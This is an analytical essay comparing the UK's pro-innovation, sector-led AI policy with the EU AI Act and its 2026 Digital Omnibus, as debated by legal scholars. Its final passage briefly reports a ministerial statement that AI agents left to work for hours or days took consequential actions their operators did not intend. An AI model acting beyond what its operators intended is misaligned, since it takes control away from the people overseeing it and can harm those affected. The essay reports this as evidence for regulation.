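# UK and EU AI regulation compared: what legal scholars said in 2023 and 2024

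## The two regimes and the scholars who compared them

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Since March 2023, its policy has been for existing regulators, such as those for finance, medicines and data protection, to deal with AI in their own fields, guided by five shared principles. The European Union has one binding law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It regulates AI across sectors, sorts systems by risk and carries heavy fines. Lawyers call the British approach sector-led and the European one horizontal.

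Legal scholars began comparing the two regimes in 2023, when the British policy was new and the European law was still a draft. Much of their disagreement comes from details of the two texts, and some comes from reading different versions of the AI Act.

### The UK's pro-innovation approach

Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, trace the British policy back to 2018, when the government agreed with a House of Lords committee that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate for the time being and that sector regulators were best placed to act. On 29 March 2023, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented the government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, to Parliament. A white paper is a statement of policy and has no legal force of its own.

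Businesses had told the UK government that AI already fell under a "complex patchwork" of legal requirements, and that the absence of cross-sector rules left them uncertain. The government proposed to fix this without a new statute and without a new regulator, which it thought would only add confusion.

The UK government also declined to write a legal definition of AI. Its white paper instead describes two characteristics, adaptivity (which Roberts and colleagues call adaptiveness) and autonomy. Adaptive systems learn patterns from data, often patterns that people cannot easily see, and may learn to draw inferences their programmers never envisaged, so their reasoning is hard to explain. Some systems are also autonomous, making decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, so it is hard to say who is responsible. Each regulator may build its own definition from these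 two characteristics, and the government promised to help where the definitions diverge.

Nor would the government attach a risk level to a whole sector or technology. Its example was critical infrastructure, where an AI system that spots superficial scratches on machinery poses little danger even though the sector sounds alarming. Regulators are to judge the likely outcome of each application, and to count the cost of not using AI as well as the cost of using it. In doing so they apply five principles:

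- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their life, and those responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
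- **Accountability and governance.** There should be clear lines of responsibility for supplying and using a system.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to contest a decision that harms them.

The principles are non-statutory. Regulators apply them with their existing powers and budgets, mostly by issuing guidance, and the government stated that the scheme "will not create new rights or new routes to redress" at this stage. The white paper gives the example of a fictional recruitment firm whose software shortlists job applicants. The equality, data protection and employment agency regulators might issue joint guidance for such a firm on what to disclose, how to check for bias and how to let candidates object. This guidance would clarify the firm's existing obligations without adding new ones.

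The plan relied on regulators' existing powers, but some regulators had warned that they lacked the statutory basis even to consider the principles. In response, the government planned to introduce a duty requiring regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. A regulator under that duty would have to show that it had taken each principle into account, but could still conclude that its sector needed no action. The government expected to legislate for this "when parliamentary time allows", but reserved the right not to do so if the voluntary version worked.

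To coordinate the regulators, ministers promised central functions within government: monitoring whether the framework worked, assessing risks across the economy, looking for new ones, supporting sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), educating businesses and the public, and keeping the framework compatible with foreign rules. Roberts and colleagues thought these functions promising in principle but found little detail about their resources or structure.

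### The AI Act

As an EU regulation, the AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is directly binding law in every member state. It puts most of its duties on the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, who uses it professionally. Their duties depend on the system's class.

The Act's highest risk category covers practices that it bans outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, dates from 2026.

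Below them are high-risk systems, which the Act permits on conditions. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can fall into this class. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, and that law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software in a surgical robot is one example. The second applies if the system is meant for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and identifying people by their faces.

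A provider can exempt a system listed in Annex III from high-risk classification by concluding that it poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, flags departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or only does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system, and national authorities can demand the documentation. Systems that profile individuals never qualify for the exemption. The lists therefore leave some room for judging a use in context, and the provider makes the first judgment. This bears on the objection, which Gikay presses hardest, that the lists are too rigid.

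Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. Before sale, the system goes through a conformity assessment to check that it meets these requirements. The provider carries out this assessment itself for nearly all Annex III uses, and only biometric systems may need an outside body to do it.

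Lighter transparency duties apply to systems of any risk class. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Providers of generative systems must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can detect them, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have their own chapter because a model that can do many things has no single use to classify. Articles 51 to 55 require every provider to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

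Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The European Commission uses the term to mean a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with equivalent impact. These providers must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or attack. The legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes them once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the Commission's *Article 51* page. A provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

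National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission alone oversees general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists two main levels of fine: up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The higher figure applies, except for small firms, so the percentage sets the maximum in both cases once turnover passes €500 million. Misleading the authorities can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. For providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a maximum of 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to impose that fine began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect.

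| | UK pro-innovation approach | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Policy; the principles are non-statutory | Binding regulation |
| Scope | All sectors, through each regulator's existing remit | All sectors, with exceptions such as defence |
| Who decides what is risky | Each regulator, case by case | The legislators, through bans and lists; providers may claim an exemption from Annex III |
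| Enforcer | Existing regulators | National authorities; the AI Office for general-purpose models and some systems |
| Sanctions | None new; only those in existing law | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

### Who compared them, and with which text

The Act changed considerably after the Commission proposed it in 2021. According to europeansources.info, the Council (the member states' governments) settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament did so on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024, and the final text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

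Huw Roberts of the Oxford Internet Institute and five co-authors published their paper on 26 May 2023, eight weeks after the UK white paper and nearly three weeks before the European Parliament agreed its position. They assessed the British plan against the government's own ambitions to have the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation" system and to lead the international conversation. Sector regulators could produce good, well-fitted rules, they argued, but pressure from central government to weaken checks, friction with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and EU decisions could all undermine the plan. They saw the greatest danger in general-purpose systems that affect many sectors at once. EU legislators were still revising their draft to deal with large language models, so there was no settled European approach to these systems for comparison.

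Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, wrote during the 2023 consultation on the white paper, so he too was comparing a British proposal with a European draft.

A year later, Asress Gikay of Brunel University London published *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism* (2024). He worked from the Act as the European Parliament had adopted it, subject only to linguistic checks, and used earlier drafts to explain how its provisions arose. Gikay calls the theory behind the British approach incrementalism, which means changing the rules step by step and sector by sector as evidence of harm appears. He defends it, with refinements, and advises the UK against copying the EU's way of classifying high-risk systems. Of the three works, his is the most reliable guide to the high-risk rules as enacted. But he left out general-purpose models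 because he thought they needed a separate analysis, so none of the three works covers the final version of the chapter that now governs the largest AI developers.

### Both regimes in December 2026

The EU has since amended its law. The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that providers needed were late, and so were many national authorities. Parliament voted on a postponement on 16 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July. It postponed the deadline and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to apply.

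High-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Because the high-risk rules do not apply yet, the scholars' predictions about what they would cost or prevent are still untested.

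Besides postponing obligations, the Omnibus softened the duty to train staff in AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and widened the AI Office's powers to cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also took machinery out of the Act's direct reach. Requirements for AI in machines will instead come through the machinery regulation, which the legislators described as a move to "a sectoral approach". The new ban on generating intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026, the same day the grace period ended for older generative systems to start marking their output.

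Roberts and colleagues warned in 2023 that revisions like those then being made for language models would no longer be possible once the Act became law. This warning was too strong, since the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 and it came into force about eight months later, with a ban added during the process in response to "nudification" apps. Still, most of the Omnibus's changes delay or lighten duties, and it leaves the Act's basic classes unchanged.

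The UK still has no general AI statute, though governments moved in 2024 and again in 2026 towards binding rules for the developers of powerful models. The duty to have due regard to the five principles, which ministers expected to introduce after an initial trial period, has not become law.

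## Coherence: listing risks or judging them in context

Coherent rules treat similar risks alike. Gikay argues that the AI Act does not do this, because it classes a system as high-risk only if it falls within one of two closed lists, the sensitive uses in Annex III or the product laws in Annex I. He calls this compartmentalised risk classification. As a result, he argues, dangerous systems missing from the lists are exempt from the high-risk duties, while harmless systems that fit a category must meet them all. The UK has no such lists and so avoids both errors, but its regulators may judge the same risk differently from one another.

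### Systems the lists miss

Some governments use software to forecast migration, which can help them prepare for new arrivals or intercept migrants' boats. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered tools that assess the risk posed by an individual who has entered the EU or wants to. It did not cover forecasting tools, which look at regions and populations. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding tools that predict "trends related to migration movement and border crossing", but the final Act used the Commission's version. Gikay thinks other laws offer migrants little protection, because developers can build forecasts from data on conflicts and disasters, which are not personal data and so fall outside data protection law. A migrant turned back at sea would also struggle to prove an interference with private life.

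Gikay overstates the gap in *New study*, Brunel University London's press release about his article, when he says that AI systems used in "migration and border management" are not considered high-risk. Annex III lists many of them under migration, asylum and border control, including lie detectors, tools that assess the risk an individual traveller poses, and tools that help officials examine asylum and visa applications. The gap he found concerns forecasting tools. Parliament proposed listing these and the negotiators left them out, so the gap is weak evidence that lawmakers cannot foresee new risks.

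His second example is software that banks use to detect money laundering, which could single out customers by race, religion or origin. Annex III covers systems that profile people during criminal investigations, but only if they are used by law enforcement bodies or on their behalf. Gikay argues that a bank reporting suspicious transactions is meeting its own legal obligation, so this entry does not apply. His reading is convincing, but the gap is smaller than the one for migration forecasts. Banks process their customers' personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still protects them.

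Gikay also compares software that audits a company's expenses to the faulty system that led to the prosecution of more than 700 UK Post Office branch managers. The scandal showed how much harm back-office software can do. But the Post Office system was conventional accounting software, so neither kind of AI rules would have covered it.

The Act requires public bodies and some private firms to assess the impact on fundamental rights only for high-risk systems, so it requires no such assessment for a system left off the lists. Gikay also feared that a proposed AI Liability Directive would give people harmed by unlisted systems less help in proving their claims. The Commission has since withdrawn that proposal.

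### The delivery robot

Gikay's example of over-regulation is a delivery robot. In a warehouse it follows set routes and poses little danger, whereas on a city street it meets cars and pedestrians. He argues that the Act ignores this difference because it classifies the robot by which product law covers it, which depends on technicalities such as seats and wheels. The Act applies in full only to products in Section A of Annex I, not to those in Section B.

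| Design of the robot | Product law | Section of Annex I in 2024 | Section since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seat and two or three wheels | Regulation 168/2013, on light vehicles | B | B |
| A seat, four wheels and a top speed above 25 km/h | Regulation 2018/858, on motor vehicles | B | B |
| Any other design | Machinery law | A | B |

A listed law makes a robot high-risk only if it covers the robot and requires an outside body to assess it. Gikay states the assessment condition in his article but does not check whether the robot meets it. In the press release, he omits the condition and says that the Act treats the robot as high-risk.

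A robot that only carries parcels has no seat, so the relevant law is machinery law. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 lets manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but it requires an outside body to assess a short list of products, including machines in which a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function. A robot that plans its route with machine learning but stops for obstacles using a conventional laser scanner would probably not be high-risk. A robot that relies on a learning system to recognise people and brake could be, though lawyers may dispute whether a model that stops learning before sale is "self-evolving". Gikay is therefore right that the place of use doesn't affect the classification, but many warehouse robots would never have been high-risk.

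The vehicle laws raise a different problem for Gikay's argument. Under Article 2(2), only the classification rule and a few other provisions apply directly to products in Section B. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight do not apply directly, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes detailed rules under the vehicle laws. A robot with a seat could therefore be classified as high-risk without being subject to any of the Act's high-risk duties. Gikay does not discuss this provision, which means that two of his three routes do not support his argument.

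The Digital Omnibus changed the third route by moving machinery to Section B. According to the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers given by an existing law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and protect people as well as the AI Act would. EUROGIP's guide *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer should not in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Most of the AI Act's duties should therefore apply through the Machinery Regulation instead, and the Commission could use that regulation to treat warehouses and streets differently.

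The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI used only for convenience, efficiency or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This would usually exempt a warehouse robot's route planner, but not the AI that controls its brakes.

Context matters after classification for systems that remain fully under the Act. Providers must assess the risks from a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and their data must suit the setting. The provider of a low-risk product would have less to analyse and fix, but would still have to pay for the documentation and assessment.

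Gikay cites an estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 for these costs, including a quality management system. The figure comes from a 2022 paper by CECIMO, an association of machine-tool manufacturers, whose members stood to pay these costs. He also cites an estimate of up to €400,000 for a smaller firm, published in 2021 by the Center for Data Innovation, which has argued against a single regulator for algorithms. Both estimates predate the final Act and the Omnibus, which lets smaller firms use simplified documentation and less elaborate quality systems.

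### Why the EU chose lists, and how it can change them

Gikay traces the lists to EU product-safety law. For decades the EU has set common safety rules for products such as toys and lifts, and required checks before sale. The Commission did not want the AI Act to disrupt these laws, so it made AI in such products subject to the existing checks. Many AI systems are not part of any regulated product, so the Commission added a second list to cover the worrying ones. Gikay thinks the result suits traditional products better than AI, and protects health and safety better than human rights.

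*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) recounts that the UK government had made a similar criticism in a 2022 policy paper, which described the EU framework as rigid, based on product safety and not granular enough. Gikay warns that the UK could still make the same mistake, because it kept some product laws inherited from the EU.

His explanation works better for Annex I than for Annex III. Decisions about jobs, credit and asylum have little to do with product safety, and EU lawmakers could have added a general test for such uses without affecting the product laws.

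The Act has two mechanisms for correcting the lists. Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III or remove them by delegated act. Gikay finds this too narrow, because any addition must fall under one of the annex's eight existing headings. He also finds it too slow, because Parliament and the Council have three months to object, extendable by another three, and the Commission may lack the political will to act.

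Gikay's doubt about political will is more serious than the concerns about narrowness and speed. The narrowness does not explain his own migration example, because forecasting tools fit under the existing migration heading and the Commission could add them if it judged them as dangerous as the uses already listed there. Six months is a long time in AI, but the Omnibus shows that the EU can pass an amending law in about eight months when it wants to.

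The other mechanism is the exemption in Article 6(3) for listed systems that pose no significant risk. Gikay considers the exemption useful but too limited. It is also too permissive, because it lets companies judge their own products. Amnesty International called it a "dangerous loophole". The exemption applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so it could not have exempted the delivery robot.

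### A general test in place of a list

Gikay wants the UK to keep but improve its step-by-step approach, known as incrementalism. The idea goes back to Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that policymakers facing complex problems should take small steps because they lack the information and mental capacity to plan comprehensively. Gikay's version has four components: sectoralism, reliance on existing law, evidence and adaptability.

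Under sectoralism, each industry has its own rules and a regulator that knows the field. A financial regulator understands harm in lending better than a general AI regulator would, and having several regulators limits the damage if one adopts a misguided policy. Gikay acknowledges that one system may fall under several regulators, who may treat similar risks differently. He cites US privacy law as a warning, since it has separate statutes for video rentals, drivers' records and children's data, among others. But he argues that this patchwork arose partly by accident, whereas the UK has planned for common principles and central coordination.

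Relying on existing law means adding rules only where it leaves a gap. UK data protection law already gives people rights when a computer alone decides whether they get credit. The transparency principle could build on these rights by requiring developers to document how their software works, so that lenders can explain its decisions. Public authorities must already consider how their decisions affect equality, but private firms have no such duty, so Gikay would look separately at whether they need one.

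The evidence component is more contentious. Gikay would tighten or loosen rules in response to actual rather than feared harm. Roberts and colleagues object to weak oversight because it allows avoidable harm and because the resulting scandals would reduce public trust and slow innovation. This objection to incrementalism is strongest where harm is hard to see. A rejected job applicant, for instance, may never learn that the hiring software was biased.

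Gikay would keep the rules adaptable by putting much of the detail in secondary legislation, which ministers can change more quickly than an Act of Parliament. He thinks the UK white paper took flexibility to an extreme by leaving regulators free to ignore its principles.

Within this system he would define high risk by a general test, covering any use of AI "likely to adversely affect public interest". A list would give examples without limiting the test. His model is Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires an organisation to assess the impact of data processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, given its nature, scope, context and purposes. The article gives three examples, including the large-scale monitoring of public places, and national authorities can publish further lists of processing that does or does not need an assessment. Under such a test, a regulator could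 class the delivery robot as high-risk on the street and low-risk in the warehouse, and could cover migration forecasts without an amendment to an annex.

The comparison with the GDPR has limits. Article 35 applies to the organisation that decides how to use the data, which knows the context. Most of the AI Act's duties fall on the provider, who may sell the same robot to a warehouse and to a city courier. Article 35 also requires only an impact assessment, so a mistake about whether it applies has less serious consequences than a mistake about whether the AI Act's full set of duties applies. Gikay's wording also has no threshold of severity, so read literally, it could make more systems high-risk than Annex III does.

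One objection is that businesses could not predict how regulators would apply such a test. Gikay concedes that terms like "adverse effect" are subjective, but argues that regulators can reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance and monitoring the market, that courts can settle disputes, and that some uncertainty is inevitable when a technology is changing.

He could also point out that closed lists have not brought certainty. He cites a 2023 study by appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI. The study examined about 100 AI systems used in companies and could not determine whether 40% of them were high-risk. It relied on a draft of the Act that predated the final wording and the Article 6(3) exemption, and its sample does not represent all AI systems. Even so, it suggests that the advantage of lists is smaller than it looks, though not that a general test would do better.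 A company unsure whether it fits a listed category would probably also be unsure about the public interest.

Gikay's answer therefore depends on regulators producing good and consistent guidance. He admits that some may be reluctant, so he wants a central AI authority with a statutory basis that could require reports from regulators, comment on their draft guidance and make non-binding recommendations on enforcement.

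### Would UK regulators agree with one another?

Roberts and colleagues agree with Gikay that context matters. They argue that software needs closer scrutiny when it makes medical decisions than when it manages supply chains. But they doubt that the regulators will act consistently. If each interprets the five principles in its own way, businesses may be confused or look for the "regulatory path of least resistance".

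Regulators had already moved at different speeds. The data protection authority was publishing guidance on AI audits by 2019, while the equality regulator published nothing on AI from 2018 to 2021. In 2020 the authorities for competition, data protection and communications tried to solve the problem themselves by setting up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the financial regulator joined a year later.

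In most fields, companies have little scope to pick a lenient regulator. A lender, for example, cannot choose to answer to the medicines regulator. The danger of this is greater for the general-purpose systems that Roberts and colleagues had in mind.

Devolution, which gives Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland their own powers in certain fields, is another source of inconsistency. The white paper covered it in only two short paragraphs. Data protection law is the same across the UK, but health and education are devolved, so the four nations have different rules on using health data to develop AI. In Scotland, two human rights bodies share responsibility for equality. Roberts and colleagues also saw a political difference between London's "pro-innovation" policy and Scotland's ambition to be an "ethical digital nation". They feared open conflict, pointing out that the UK government had recently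 blocked a Scottish law on gender recognition because of its possible effects on UK-wide equality law.

However, devolution does not clearly favour the European model. Roberts and colleagues note that a single UK law on AI would have to rest on powers held in London or have the devolved governments' consent. Otherwise Parliament would have to break the convention that it does not normally legislate on devolved matters without consent. This helps explain why the UK chose a sector-led system.

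*Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) reports that critics still worry that loose coordination could lead to inconsistent rules and inadequate oversight of high-risk uses. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023), however, warns that the EU's central committee could have trouble with efficiency and scale.

Gikay and Roberts et al. propose similar remedies. Both want to put the common principles on a statutory footing and create a strong central body to coordinate the regulators. Roberts et al. would add regular meetings of ministers from the four nations.

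### Hybrids, and what the Omnibus fixed

Hacker (2023), in *AI Regulation in Europe*, argues for combining the two models. He considers the AI Act a step in the right direction but thinks its shortcomings could hold AI back. His hybrid would keep elements of the European law and add agility and safe harbours, which treat a firm as compliant if it follows specified steps.

Under the Act's existing safe harbour, providers who follow official European technical standards are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But the standards bodies have not finished their work, and Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Omnibus did little about this, calling its changes "more cosmetic than real". A provider who could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. She also doubts that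 standards written for all sectors can work, since one that suits healthcare may mean little for policing or education. This applies the argument for sector-led regulation to technical standards.

Raposo credits the Omnibus with some improvements, including the ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent and a procedure that lets one body assess a product under several laws. But "cosmetic" understates the changes for products. Besides moving machinery, the Omnibus requires the Commission to identify by August 2027 where other product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that it can limit overlapping duties. These changes move the EU towards sector rules, which addresses part of Gikay's complaint about over-regulation.

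His complaint about gaps still applies, because the Omnibus did not change the uses listed in Annex III, the Commission's power to amend them or the conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption. It also made that exemption harder to scrutinise, because providers who claim it no longer have to register a summary of their reasons.

Civil society groups criticised the Omnibus for weakening the Act. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several European organisations, calls it a rollback of safeguards that had not yet begun to apply. Raposo, by contrast, thinks the Act demands too much, but both Raposo and these groups blame the unfinished standards. The Omnibus tells the Commission to request the standards "without undue delay" but sets no date for their completion.

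## Enforcement and general-purpose AI

Supporters and critics of the UK model agreed that its principles were too weak without a statutory duty behind them. Without such a duty, a regulator could legally ignore the five principles, and a company could legally ignore guidance based on them unless it also breached an existing statute.

### The missing duty

Roberts and colleagues pointed out that guidance protects people only as well as the legislation behind it. They also complained that central government was weakening checks on AI while relying on regulators to do more. A data protection bill then before Parliament, for example, would have abolished the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, but the bill lapsed when Parliament closed for the 2024 election. Roberts and colleagues wanted the principles put in statute, and they also wanted regulators to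 have stronger powers and more capacity.

Gikay also wants a duty on regulators and a central AI authority. Gikay's article mentions a "UK AI Bill" that would create such an authority directly after describing the white paper, so a reader could easily mistake the bill for government policy. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbencher, introduced it as a private member's bill in November 2023, without ministers' backing. The proposed authority would have looked for gaps between regulators' remits, and businesses using AI would have had to appoint a responsible officer. The House of Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it fell later that month because of the election, about five weeks before Gikay's article came out. Lord Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025. It had not become law when that parliamentary session ended in spring 2026, and private members' bills do not carry over to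 the next session.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, reached a similar view in its July 2023 report *Regulating AI in the UK*. It found that recruitment, policing and much of central government had no dedicated regulator or were only partly covered. The institute also commissioned AWO, a data rights agency, to analyse whether existing law filled those gaps. AWO found that data protection and equality law often failed to prevent harm or give people a practical way to seek redress, partly because people may not know that software made a decision about them. The institute recommended a statutory duty on regulators, more funding and an AI ombudsman to handle complaints.

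The government delayed the duty because it feared that early statutory requirements would harm innovation. In its February 2024 response to the consultation, it kept the voluntary version and asked leading regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. It also offered them a total of £10 million for skills and tools, which the House of Commons science committee called clearly insufficient.

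Both sides probably overstated the importance of the duty to have regard to the principles. It would have obliged regulators to think about AI, but it would not have given them the power to demand a company's test results or the staff to read them. Powers and staff matter more, and complaints about both have continued. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asks for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. On cyber security, Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a Lords committee urged ministers to make sure regulators have the resources to enforce the rules.

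### Government as a user of AI

Albert Sanchez-Graells thought that a duty on existing regulators would not cover the public sector at all. Sector-led regulation needs a regulator for each sector, and no regulator is responsible for supervising AI in government. The data protection and equality regulators can act on parts of what a department does, but neither decides whether its software is fit for use. Public bodies would therefore have to regulate AI through their purchasing contracts, even though they often know less than the supplier and want the project to go ahead. He proposed an independent authority for AI in the public sector, which would set binding requirements and approve projects before public bodies could use them.

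The government's record on transparency supports his doubts about self-regulation. In February 2024 it told departments to publish records of the algorithms they use in dealing with the public, as a policy rather than a legal requirement. The *Guardian* found that by late November no department had registered a system since the rule was announced. Several records followed in December.

Under prior approval, an authority that had to clear every chatbot on a council website would soon have a backlog, so it would need some way to separate trivial projects from serious ones. That would bring back the problem of classifying risk, on which Gikay and the EU disagree.

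### Facial recognition by police and by a shop

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, and an operator decides what to do about a possible match. Roberts and colleagues cite the College of Policing's guidance on the technology as a success of the sector-led approach, because it showed forces in England and Wales how to comply with existing law and required no new statute.

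In 2020 the Court of Appeal showed that existing law could restrain the police when it ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, its data protection assessment was deficient, and it had not done enough to check the software for bias. The ruling rested on human rights law, data protection law and the equality duty on public bodies, all of which still bind the police.

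A shop that scans customers' faces for suspected thieves has fewer duties than a public body, because neither the Human Rights Act nor the public sector equality duty binds it directly. But it may not discriminate against customers, and data protection law treats a face scan used to identify someone as especially sensitive. The shop therefore needs a specific legal ground, such as preventing crime, and must assess the risks beforehand. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can fine companies up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In February 2024 the commissioner ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face and fingerprint scans to check staff attendance. A year earlier, the commissioner had accepted that Facewatch, which supplies facial recognition to shops, had a legitimate purpose once it had made changes.

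The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. British police need no such approval, and they also use it to look for people wanted for lesser offences.

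The ban does not cover a shop acting for itself. If other law permits the shop's face-scanning system at all, the system would be high-risk, but the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. Until then, shops in the EU, like those in Britain, are regulated mainly by data protection law, which can be strict. In 2021 the Spanish data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning shoppers' faces.

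Gikay argued that the evidence did not justify a ban like the EU's, because live facial recognition had led to no wrongful arrests in the UK by the end of 2023. Two cases from February 2024 do not contradict that claim, but they show that false matches can harm people without leading to an arrest. The Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge after a false match, held him for nearly half an hour and threatened him with arrest. Staff at a Home Bargains shop searched a woman's bag and told her to leave after Facewatch's system wrongly identified her as a thief.

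Police also use facial recognition after the event, to compare an image from a crime scene with stored photographs. The *Guardian* reported in February 2026 that, after a false match, Thames Valley Police had arrested a man in Southampton over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. The case does not contradict Gikay's claim, which concerns live systems. The AI Act's rule on prior approval would not necessarily have prevented the arrest, since it exempts the initial identification of a suspect based on facts linked to the crime. However, the Act would bar officers from taking a decision that harms someone on the basis of the match alone.

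British legislation has moved slowly here. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions but kept stricter limits for those based on sensitive data, including biometrics. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework for police facial recognition, effectively admitting that guidance and general law were no longer enough.

### Who enforces the AI Act

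The EU and the UK also differ less in enforcement than they seem to, because both divide it among several regulators. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the authorities that already oversee medical devices or lifts also oversee the AI in them. Financial supervisors oversee the high-risk systems that banks use in their regulated business, and data protection authorities generally oversee those used by the police. A bank in Frankfurt and a bank in London would both deal with a financial regulator about their credit-scoring software.

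The German regulator, though, will have a detailed list of duties to enforce, and powers to demand documents and take a system off the market. It cannot use these powers for credit scoring until the postponed duties apply. Enforcement for most high-risk uses therefore still depends on older law in both the UK and the EU. The EU's lead so far is in its bans and its rules for general-purpose models.

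### One model in every sector

A bank, a hospital and a school may all build products on the same language model. Roberts and colleagues thought the UK's approach was weakest here, because each regulator sees only how the model is used in its own field and none is responsible for the model. If the model has a flaw, the financial regulator can tell banks to stop using it but cannot make the developer fix it for everyone. The government admitted in its white paper that it was "not yet clear" how responsibility would be divided along the supply chain. Three years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers were still too free to pass liability on to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm.

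The argument is strongest for dangers that no existing law addresses. Some British regulators already work across sectors and can act against developers directly. Answering for the government in the Lords, Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules among those that apply to AI. The Information Commissioner can therefore investigate a developer that trains a model on personal data unlawfully. But none of these laws covers whether a model can break into computer networks, or whether it will keep to its instructions when working alone.

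Gikay said little about general-purpose AI models but was wary of the alarm about them. He complained that a 2023 statement by technology executives and academics compared the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war without explaining how AI posed such a threat. He also cited the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who suspected large companies of using regulation to suppress competition from open-source developers.

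Under Gikay's own theory, new rules should wait for evidence of harm, and some evidence has since appeared for autonomous systems. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) described incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had reported over the summer. AI agents, left to work on tasks for hours or days, had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. An incrementalist would act on this sort of evidence, although it does not show a risk of extinction. The incidents arise from the models themselves, not from any one sector's use of them.

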